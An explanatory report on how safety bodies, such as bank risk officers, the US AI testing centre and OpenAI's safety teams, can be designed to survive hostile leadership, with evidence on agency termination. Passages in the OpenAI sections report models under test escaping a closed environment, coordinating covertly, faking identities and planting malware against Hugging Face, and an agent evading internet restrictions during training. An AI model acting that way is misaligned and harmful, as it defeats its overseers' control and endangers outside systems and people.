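# Designing safety functions that survive hostile future leadership

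## What has to survive, and how a new leader can end it

A safety function is a standing body or office with a duty to check for danger and to warn of it, report it or stop it. Examples include a bank's chief risk officer, the team at an AI company that tests new models for dangerous abilities, and the inspector general of a US government department, who audits the department and looks for abuse. Some safety functions can halt what they object to, but many can only report it and rely on others to act.

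Most of the safety functions discussed here are part of the organisation they oversee. Its leaders appoint and pay their staff and decide what information they may see. That arrangement works while the leaders want the function, as those who set it up usually do. It becomes a problem under a hostile successor, meaning a later leader, or the same leader after a change of mind, who wants to weaken or remove the function. Such a leader may sincerely think the function is wasteful, and may occasionally be right. US presidents have dismissed inspectors general, and AI companies have closed safety teams they had founded.

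### Name, staff, powers and work

A safety function's name, staff, powers and work can each survive a change of leader without the others, so saying that the function "survived" is ambiguous. Scholars of government have drawn part of this distinction for decades. Peter deLeon's RAND Corporation paper, *Public policy termination*, separates the ending of a governmental function from the ending of an organisation.

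The US government's AI testing office shows how the four can change separately. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2025 the Trump administration was preparing to rename it, and an early draft of the announcement left its responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) announced that CAISI would stay within NIST and act as the AI industry's main government contact for testing. By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

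Much of the centre's work continued after it was renamed. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said that renegotiated versions of its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still running, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It kept a small staff of roughly 30 people, by CNN's count. It had almost no powers to lose. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it, and that no statute sets out its responsibilities. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of AI models, though it continued to carry them out.

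A designer therefore has to decide whether a protection is for the work, the staff, the powers or the name. The purpose is to preserve the work. Staff and powers matter because the work depends on them, and protecting the name has very little value.

### The moves open to a hostile successor

A leader who wants to be rid of a safety function has at least eight ways to go about it.

- Repeal the mandate. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had assigned NIST much of its work on AI safety. The institute outlived the order.
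- Dismiss the head. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns took charge of CAISI.
- Leave posts empty. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Four months later the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.
- Cut money or computing power. The head of Denmark's environment agency, Steen Gade, resigned two years into a centre-right government that Gade believed wanted to starve environmental work of funds. In an AI company computing power is a second budget, since a team that cannot run models cannot test them.
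- Reorganise. Officials at the US testing centre recently received a request to report informally to an office of the White House, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House will mute the centre's findings; others think the move could bring it prominence and money.
- Withhold information. This can work in both directions. CAISI had orders to stop communicating with the public, CNN reported, and even meetings with other agencies were off limits to it.
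- Appoint a compliant head. Often a government need only wait for a term to end. Portugal's declined to reappoint the chairman of its competition authority, Abel Mateus, who had quarrelled with ministers over tough measures against former state-owned utilities.
- Ignore the findings. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. By Transformer's account the tests had little influence on that decision, which came out of a struggle among people with the president's ear.

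Repeal is the easiest of these to see and to fight. *Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021), a law review article on US agencies, distinguishes the repeal of rules from "structural deregulation", a president's erosion of an agency's staffing, leadership, resources, expertise and reputation. Repealing a rule normally requires a public procedure, and opponents can challenge the result in court. A president can leave a post vacant without giving notice or reasons, and the main US statute on agency procedure exempts personnel matters from its rulemaking requirements. President Nixon refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated (impoundment), and President Reagan deliberately left agencies short of staff. In 2025 Freeman and Jacobs applied the label to the second Trump administration in *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'*.

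Freeman and Jacobs are concerned with steps that leave an agency unable to do the job the law gives it, not with the ordinary changes of priority expected from a new president. This is a usable test of hostility, but it is hard to apply at the time because each step tends to be small. It is even harder to apply inside a company, because a chief executive who deprives a safety team of resources usually faces less procedure than a president does.

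A leader can also combine several of these moves without breaking any rule. MF Global, a US futures broker, lost $141 million overnight to unauthorised trading in February 2008. On the advice of two consulting firms, it hired a chief risk officer, Michael Roseman, who reported to the chief executive and regularly briefed the board. The board approved written limits on the firm's risk-taking. In March 2010, after three years of losses, the chief executive resigned. The next chief executive, Jon Corzine, took the firm in an entirely new direction, as staff of the U.S. House of Representatives (2012) recounted, which included large bets on European government bonds.

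Roseman (2012), in *Statement of Michael K. Roseman*, told Congress how the firm then raised its limits. In March 2010 it held less than $500 million in the bonds of Italy, Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Greece. That summer Roseman and Corzine agreed on a ceiling of $1 billion. Holdings reached $1.5 to $2 billion by mid-September and $3.5 to $4 billion by late October, when management had Roseman ask the board for a $4.75 billion limit. He presented the request in November with scenarios in which all the firm's lenders demanded more collateral at once. Some directors called the scenarios implausible, and the board approved the increase on condition of a review in early 2011. In January 2011 the company replaced Roseman with immediate effect.

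The new risk officer, Michael Stockman, at first reported to the chief operating officer, according to American Banker, whereas Roseman had reported to the chief executive. Members of Congress later suggested that Stockman was a "yes man", which he denied, according to Risk.net's *Former MF Global CRO Stockman a 'yes man', Congress charges*. The bet grew to $6.3 billion, and in October 2011 MF Global collapsed in what CNNMoney (2012) ranked as the eighth-largest bankruptcy in US history. Roseman testified that his views on risk "certainly played a factor" in his dismissal, according to Fox Business' *Ex-MF Global Risk Officer Says Ousted After Warnings*. The evidence for the motive is mainly Roseman's own account, and he had an interest in the story. The rise in the limits is less open to dispute. Large increases had to go to the board, and this one did, but the directors sided with Corzine.

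### Independence in law and in practice

A body's legal independence is how free the rules make it from the leader. These rules set how long its head serves, who may dismiss the head and for what reasons, and who controls the budget. Its actual independence is how free it is in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti argue in *The independence of regulatory authorities* that statutes shape actual independence but don't fully determine it.

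Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, note that an agency may also be freer in practice than its statute suggests, because drafters in Commonwealth countries typically give ministers broad powers over agencies without anyone expecting them to use those powers regularly. This freedom offers little protection against a hostile successor, who can use the powers already in the statute.

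Hanretty and Koop also tried to measure how much the legal rules matter. They traced the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries and scored each regulator's actual independence from two figures. These were the share of changes of government followed within six months by a new agency head, and turnover (one divided by the average number of years a head stayed). They put both figures on a common scale, averaged them and subtracted the result from one, so that a higher score meant more independence. The Greek financial markets regulator scored badly. After the 2004 election, the new government replaced its entire board.

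Stronger legal protection was associated with more actual independence, but the effect was modest. A rise of one standard deviation in legal independence was associated with a rise of about 0.2 in the score for actual independence, which had a standard deviation of 0.82. A country's respect for the rule of law had by far the largest effect. The number of political actors who had to agree before a government could act also mattered.

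The finding depends on adjustments for other differences between countries. Without them, the correlation between legal and actual independence in these data was only 0.03. A head may also stay in office for years by being obedient. Hanretty and Koop looked for this among the 26 longest-serving heads and saw little sign of it, but an official who gives way quietly would not show up in tenure figures. Still, legal rules have one great advantage for a designer, who can change them but cannot write respect for law into a statute.

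### Lasting and working

A safety function is durable if it continues to exist, and effective if it changes what happens. An office with a guaranteed budget and a head whom nobody can dismiss could last for decades without preventing anything if it had no right to see documents. Transformer judged that CAISI was not under threat but that the administration had sidelined it. MF Global kept the post of chief risk officer after Roseman's warnings but replaced him.

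The UK's AI Security Institute, like CAISI, has no direct regulatory powers, but it appears to carry more weight in its government. It has almost six times CAISI's funding, its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models have listed vulnerabilities it found. That influence may still depend heavily on who is prime minister, because it rests on money and personal access.

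A safety function's long survival is weak evidence that its protections are good, because a hostile successor has no reason to attack a function that never obstructs anyone.

### Five questions to ask of any protection

Whatever form a protection takes, the same questions bring out how much it would hold against a leader who wanted it gone:

1. Who can remove this protection?
2. Whose consent do they need?
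3. How long does it take?
4. Who would notice?
5. Who could go to court?

The second question is about locks and veto holders. A lock is a rule that makes a protection harder to undo than an ordinary decision, and a veto holder is a person or body whose consent is needed to change the protection. MF Global's limits had a lock, with the board as veto holder, but it failed because the board agreed with the chief executive. A second lock would have helped only if its holder had disagreed with them. CAISI's freedom to publish had no such lock, because no statute set out the centre's role. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee took up in June 2026, would write that role into law, and the administration would then need Congress to change it.

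Delay gives other people time to object. Burns had four days at CAISI, and MF Global's agreed ceiling rose from $1 billion to $4.75 billion in about five months. People also have to know about a change before they can object to it. In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department about CAISI's silence and its lack of a director. Roseman told Congress about MF Global in February 2012, three months after the bankruptcy.

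A court challenge requires someone whose rights the removal breached. Roseman's employment agreement entitled him to severance, $1.35 million by American Banker's figures, but did not prevent his dismissal. CAISI has no statutory duty to publish that its staff or the public could ask a judge to enforce. Even where a statute exists, Freeman and Jacobs expect US courts to offer little help against a president who weakens an agency, and they look to Congress instead.

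## How company safety teams have been closed

Most safety teams at AI companies exist only because management put them on the organisation chart. No statute creates such a team, and the chief executive can close it in a day without anyone else's agreement. Staff and reporters will probably notice, but nobody can go to court to challenge the closure. This arrangement is the baseline for judging stronger ones.

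Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It closed three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had closed a fourth, which OpenAI denies. Sam Altman was chief executive throughout this period. The board had dismissed him in November 2023 but reinstated him within days. If OpenAI's leadership became hostile to these teams, it was because Altman changed his mind, not because a successor took over.

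### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which was to find ways to control future AI systems more capable than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a researcher. In the founding statement, quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, the company warned that such systems could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

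OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but the team's share never came close to that, according to six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024). OpenAI set its computing budgets every quarter. Researchers could ask for more capacity between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned this team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions. The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to an April 2026 summary by Tech Brew.

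Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then depends on what the promise meant, which nobody told the team. One of Kahn's sources listed some possible readings: 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. On the loosest reading, the New Yorker's figure was on schedule, and the fourth year would have had to supply the remaining 14% to 17%. The percentages also applied only to what OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. A promise this vague is hard to break, so it gave the team very little to enforce. The promise needed at least a figure for each year and somebody outside management with the right to check it.

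Five sources said that access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman's reinstatement, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage went back to the beginning. Both accounts may be right if the shortage started early and then got worse, but the first suggests that the team relied on one patron, and the second that OpenAI never funded it properly, even while Sutskever was there.

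OpenAI closed the team over a few days in May 2024. Sutskever left, Leike resigned two days later, and the company told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that they would be reassigned. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and described an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories for making later, more powerful ones safe. This was the closest OpenAI came to giving a reason for the closure. That emphasis is a defensible judgement about research, but it sets aside the problem the team existed to solve. Fortune (2024) reported that within two weeks OpenAI had announced a Safety and Security Committee, whose role was to make recommendations to the board rather than do research.

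In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit the company that April, said some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects. He also estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of very capable AI were left by August. His count covers more than the Superalignment team, and he described people "individually giving up" over many months, so the team's closure doesn't explain all the departures. Still, a promise to reassign staff is weak evidence of how long they will stay.

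### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's term for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after six years at the company. OpenAI moved the team's economists under a new chief economist and everyone else to other teams. In his message to colleagues, Brundage did not give the company's reason for breaking up the team. His own reasons for leaving included wanting more independence and more freedom to publish. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI.

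Brundage's team ended because OpenAI chose not to appoint another leader after he left. There is no sign that anybody forced him out, and OpenAI offered to support his later work. Hostile future executives could close a safety team the same way, by waiting for its leader to resign and not appointing a replacement.

Some of the projects passed to Mission Alignment, a team that Josh Achiam had started building the month before. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) describes the team as responsible both for explaining the company's goals to staff and the public and for keeping AGI development in line with human interests, including in adversarial and high-stakes situations. The team had six or seven people, which seems too few to have made much progress on the second, larger job.

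OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment on 11 February 2026 and confirmed that it had given the members other roles, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026). A spokesperson said they would do similar work and described the change as routine restructuring at a fast-growing company. Achiam became chief futurist, assigned to study how the world will respond to AGI, and had left OpenAI by August. Any work that AGI Readiness handed to Mission Alignment had therefore moved twice in about sixteen months. Each transfer looks harmless on its own, and may have been, but an outsider would struggle to follow any one project through both.

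### Preparedness

The Preparedness team was closer to the company's decisions about releasing models. OpenAI set it up in late 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, to assess whether its models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways to contain those risks. OpenAI (2023) described a Preparedness Framework that October and published the first version in December. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" must also have safeguards in place during development.

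The team did not make the final decisions. Under the later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, management can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

The team's leadership changed often. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to another research role, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry*. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to work on healthcare applications, and a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. He held the post for about five months.

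According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and made senior staff in existing teams responsible for areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of self-improving AI, and that nobody seems to have lost a job. OpenAI called the change part of a "streamlining process" before it sold shares to the public. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman said that more capable models needed stronger safeguards, and that the restructuring would bring research, safety and security closer to model development.

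The timing looked bad because earlier in the summer OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and tools.

On 18 August OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement. They all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget apologized for the earlier version of its story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said that Scandinaro's departure as head was the only change. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW updated its own story that day.

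The two accounts agree that separate people lead separate areas of risk and that nobody holds the post of head of preparedness. They disagree about whether a team still connects those people. According to OpenAI, Jain is responsible for the whole risk picture as one part of a larger job. TNW called Preparedness the third safety structure that OpenAI had taken apart, but that count leaves out Mission Alignment. Including it gives three closures and one disputed case, Preparedness.

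### Microsoft, Meta and Twitter

Other companies have closed similar teams. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, had about 30 people in 2020. Microsoft moved most of them to other teams in October 2022 and laid off the roughly seven who remained in March 2023, according to the newsletter Platformer. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which set company policy. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to generative AI products, while saying it would keep investing in safety.

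Twitter is the only one of these cases that involved a new owner. Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company in late October 2022 and about a week later dismissed nearly all of its machine learning ethics team, which had studied whether the site's algorithms treated people unfairly. He dismissed about half of the company's staff in the same round, so the team's dismissal is weak evidence that he objected to its work in particular.

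### Central or dispersed safety staff

OpenAI's argument for spreading safety staff among the people who build models has some force. A specialist who sits with the engineers can hear about a risky change before anyone makes it. A separate team may hear of it late, and TNW pointed out that such a team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Many security departments have moved their staff closer to engineering for this reason. The attack on Hugging Face also offers some support, because the danger arose during testing inside OpenAI's own research systems, where a team that mainly rates models before release could easily miss it.

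The main drawback is that nobody may be left who is responsible for safety as a whole. According to TNW, the models in the Hugging Face attack coordinated over months, faked identities and planted malware. A cybersecurity specialist would recognise the malware. It is less clear which of the three leaders (for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement) would have been responsible for noticing that models under test were working together outside their limits. A head of safety with enough time and authority might have noticed.

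Reporting lines also matter more once staff disperse. A specialist whose pay and promotion depend on a product's manager has a reason to find the product safe enough. MF Global's second risk officer, who reported to the chief operating officer, had a milder conflict of interest of this kind.

A hostile successor can close a central safety team with one decision, but the closure makes news. Staff spread across other teams are harder to remove all at once but much easier to remove unnoticed, because a manager can reassign one person and leave another's post empty without announcing anything. Reporters could say that Superalignment had about 25 people when it closed, but nobody outside OpenAI can easily count the people who now do similar work in other teams. Resources also become harder to track. After Superalignment closed, no team remained to claim the 20% of compute that OpenAI had promised.

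A company can have safety specialists work alongside engineers while a central safety office hires them, sets their pay and assembles their findings, and one named person signs the overall judgement. OpenAI's denial describes something fairly close to this. Whether it works that way depends on details the denial leaves out, above all who sets the research leaders' pay and whether Jain can hold back a release that management wants. On present evidence, the engineering argument is a good reason to have safety staff work alongside engineers, but a weak reason to abolish the office they report to.

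### The slowdown and pauses of 2026

OpenAI's actions between August and October 2026 are the best available evidence that safety work can outlast a safety team. Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused for two weeks some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.

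On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. The company suspended work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Its framework required this slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

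OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 1 September it published *Path to Astra* (2026), which rated Astra Critical, the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, and judged the new safeguards good enough for release. Later that month an AI agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, as IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

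All this was expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the extra computing power for monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. The 20% promised to Superalignment was a share of something different, so the match is a coincidence, but this time the company was running the safeguards. It was also preparing to sell shares, which made it an awkward time to delay a flagship model. A threshold system that Mądry's team helped to introduce in 2023 seems to have affected a costly decision three years and several reorganisations later.

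What the slowdown shows depends on whether Preparedness had been closed. If OpenAI's denial is accurate, the team still existed in August, so the slowdown cannot show that the team's work outlasted it. If the Financial Times was right, the Astra decision came about a week after the closure, which is too soon for neglect to show. Most of the people who had run Preparedness were still at the company, and their tests and thresholds were still up to date. The two-week pause may also have begun while the team was intact, because OpenAI said only that it followed the Hugging Face incident.

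A bigger limitation is that OpenAI's safeguards did not have to hold in 2026 against a leader determined to go ahead. Management appears to have wanted the pauses, or at least accepted them. The framework lets management reject the advisory group's recommendations, and no public account describes anyone at the top trying to push ahead with Astra and failing. There was also outside pressure from House Democrats, who had written to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents acting outside their limits, and from a British regulator, which said it was monitoring the problem.

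The same events are a reason not to rely too heavily on a central team. According to TNW, the breakout went undetected for months, and the Preparedness team existed then. OpenAI admitted that it had focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools.

Written rules appear to have lasted better than the team structure. Besides the thresholds, OpenAI now has a rule for alarms. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This design is useful because staff are expected to stop the activity when they are unsure, without having to persuade management first. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published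 during the September pause, the company went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Management can still rewrite these rules, just as it can reorganize teams, but the law also requires some of the underlying work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company's practices correspond to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Even if a chief executive closed every safety team, the company would still have to meet its legal obligations to regulators.

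### What the news leaves out

Reporters write about safety teams that companies close, but rarely about teams that have checked models competently for years. A designer therefore cannot use the known closures to estimate how often company safety teams close, or to judge whether AI companies are worse than other companies. OpenAI also gets unusually close coverage, and accounts for four of the seven cases here.

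Quiet decline is also missing from the public record. OpenAI made no public announcement when it moved Mądry out of Preparedness, and Candela's departure became known only weeks later, when he posted about his new role. Current staff have reasons to keep silent. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Much of what is public therefore comes from people who have left, often unhappily. The press can also report too much. TNW acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its story about Preparedness.

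A fairer study would use the method that Hanretty and Koop applied to European regulators. It would list every safety team at the large AI developers on a given date, before anyone knew which would last, and follow all of them for several years. It would record who led each team, how many staff and how large a computing budget it had, and when it last delayed a release. Few companies regularly publish any of this information, so the study would need their cooperation or a law requiring them to report it.

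## Choosing the legal instrument that creates the function

If a safety team exists only on the organisation chart, management can abolish it by redrawing the chart. A founder who wants the function to be harder to remove has to put it into a written rule, and the kind of rule determines whose agreement a hostile successor will need to remove it.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
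| Internal memo | The manager who issued it, or anyone above | The same day, usually unannounced |
| Published company policy | The chief executive, sometimes with the board | Days or weeks, but outsiders can compare versions |
| Executive order | The president alone | The same day, in public |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress with the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | Months or years |
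| Constitution | In the US, two-thirds of each house and three-quarters of the states | Years, if ever |

Executive orders and company policies, in the middle of this ranking, are hard to place relative to each other. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* explains that a valid executive order has the force of law until a president, Congress or a court ends it. It therefore has more authority than any company policy. But a president can revoke an order without anyone else's consent, while a company's leader can't change a policy that only the board can amend. (A company's charter, which is harder to change than its policies, is a separate option.) The largest gain in durability comes from moving from an order to a statute, because a president needs other people's votes to repeal a statute.

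Few founders can write a safety function into a constitution. South Africa's 1996 constitution established the Public Protector, who investigates misconduct in government, but the US constitution contains nothing comparable.

### What a stronger instrument costs

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Biden signed the order that prompted it. Putting the same office into statute has taken far longer, even though the idea has supporters in both parties. MeriTalk traces it to a bipartisan task force in the previous Congress. A House committee approved a bill to establish the office in statute on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but both houses still had to pass it.

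A statute also needs votes from people who may want a weaker body. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a wider draft bill in June 2026. FedScoop reported that it would authorise $100 million a year for the centre for three years and have it develop voluntary guidelines. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed that the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). A founder who holds out for mandatory reviews may get nothing, but settling for voluntary guidelines may lead Congress to consider the matter closed.

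Concessions can also make a law easier to undo. Scheffler (2024) studied the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and found that Congress or the courts had repealed or cut back several of its most consequential provisions, some before they took effect. Scheffler attributes this partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a law to pass leave it less secure.

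The remaining drawback of a statute is inflexibility. Biden's order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and let the Commerce Department change that number. Such a number goes out of date quickly, and if Congress sets it in a statute, only Congress can update it. Drafters usually solve this by putting the duty in the statute and leaving the number to officials, but a hostile successor could then raise the threshold until no model met it. A more careful drafter would let officials lower the threshold on their own but require a veto holder's consent to raise it.

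### Why founders and opponents both spoil the design

*The politics of bureaucratic structure* (Moe, 1989) argues that many public agencies have awkward designs because the groups that create them know their opponents may soon be in charge. The founders therefore limit the number and power of political appointees, resist formal oversight by politicians, look for a safe location within government and prefer court-like procedures for making decisions. These protections slow the agency, and the founders lose control over it along with everyone else. Uncertainty about the future leads them to accept designs they "would never favor on technical grounds alone".

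An agency's opponents usually have enough votes to demand concessions. Moe expects them to ask for "structures that work against effective performance" and for ways that politicians can interfere with the agency. The agency can therefore start with defects introduced both by supporters who wanted to protect it and by opponents who wanted it to fail.

Moe's theory is a useful warning, but it makes motives look easier to read than they are. Someone who argues that AI testing should be voluntary may want the testing office to fail, or may believe that companies will share more if nobody forces them. A designer doesn't need to know which, and can judge each clause by what a hostile leader could do with it, no matter who proposed it. The founders' own protections deserve the same suspicion, since a safety function with very little oversight is also hard to correct when it does its job badly.

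Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, raises the more basic objection that insulating an agency achieves little if the next government can abolish it. Whether governments can do this is partly an empirical question.

### How long US agencies last

Lewis used the US government's official manual to list the 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 that met his criteria, and recorded when each one ended. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended (59%, although the article gives 62%). An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies disappeared over half a century, but it left out every agency that was both created and abolished between its start and end dates.

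To compare agencies of different ages, Lewis used the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If 100 agencies are open on 1 January and four of them close during the year, the hazard rate for that year is 4%. Lewis's data contain 251 endings in 6,550 agency-years, an average of just under 4% a year.

Agencies created by statute had about half the risk of being terminated in any given year as those created by executive action, after adjustment for war, unemployment, party control and other factors. An agency with a 4% annual risk has a 44% chance of lasting twenty years, compared with 67% for one with a 2% risk.

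An agency's hazard rate rose by about 67% when the president came from the opposite party to the one in office at its creation. When the same party controlled Congress and the presidency, the rate roughly doubled. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that an agency with a statute and an unfriendly president is slightly safer than one with a friendly president and no statute. Agencies fared worst when they were created under one party's full control and later faced the other party in full control, which made them about 20% less likely to survive ten years.

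Some of the statute's apparent benefit probably comes from wide support for the agency. Congress tends to pass statutes for agencies that already have it, and it would help an agency survive whatever its legal basis. Lewis could adjust for which party was in power but not for how popular each agency was, so half is better read as an upper estimate of the effect of the legal form alone.

The study also measures whether agencies continued to exist, which is the wrong measure for some purposes. Lewis counted an agency as surviving if it had only changed its name or moved whole into a larger one, and an agency that a president had left with too few staff would still count. The data leave out advisory bodies, small programme offices and inspectors general, which together perform many of the safety functions most relevant to a designer. They also end in 1997, well before the Trump administration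 dismantled the US Agency for International Development in 2025. That agency had a basis in a 1998 statute, and the administration did not wait for Congress to repeal it. A statute makes it unlawful to abolish an agency without Congress, but someone still has to enforce the statute.

Two of Lewis's examples are closer to safety functions than the averages are. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics annoyed members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts, and President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished it and divided its work between two other agencies. The Office of Technology Assessment, created by statute in 1972, advised Congress on science and technology until a new Republican majority closed it in 1995. The statute offered little protection once the legislature itself came under hostile leadership.

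### Age and the first few years

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used much of the same data to ask how risk changes with age. Across 395 agencies, the hazard rate started low, peaked at around five years and then fell, although the rate in the second year was statistically indistinguishable from that in the fifth. This pattern does not fit an older theory that agencies are most vulnerable when new and become safer as they gain allies. It also does not fit Moe's argument, which suggests that an agency is safest at first and becomes vulnerable as the coalition behind it breaks up.

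Carpenter and Lewis attribute the pattern to learning by politicians, who find out whether an agency is any good mainly from rare and usually bad events. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so they wait for evidence before acting. The pattern remained after adjusting for changes of party, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the next president arrives at about five years. If they are right, a new safety function will probably face its hardest test after its first few controversies, and its founders should have the stronger legal instrument in place before then.

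This study also distinguishes more ways of creating an agency. Compared with agencies created by executive order, those created by statute had a hazard rate about 65% lower, and those created by a reorganisation plan, a presidential proposal that Congress had a chance to block, had a rate about 57% lower. Agencies created by a department's own order had a rate about a third lower than those created by the president's. That last difference is uncertain, and is not statistically significant in one version of the analysis, but it conflicts with the idea that an order from a more senior official always gives better protection. A president's order may be a more attractive target.

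Programmes, like agencies, seem vulnerable to political change. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) tracked US domestic programmes created from 1971 onwards and found that they were more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had shifted from what it was when they were enacted. A programme can also lose its funding while the agency that runs it survives, so a designer should protect the programme as well as the agency.

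### How often presidents revoke orders

Most executive orders are never revoked, but they are more vulnerable under presidents who disagree with those who signed them. Thrower (2017), in *The Political Determinants of Executive Order Longevity*, found this pattern by analysing revocations between 1937 and 2013, following orders year by year as the political climate changed. Thrower's later manuscript, *Between Two Fires*, reports that presidents had revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and amended 21%.

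*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) corrected Thrower's data and extended them to January 2021, which gave nearly 6,500 executive orders. About three-quarters had never been revoked. The baseline chance that an order would be revoked during the next presidential term was 11%, and it rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president was from the opposing party.

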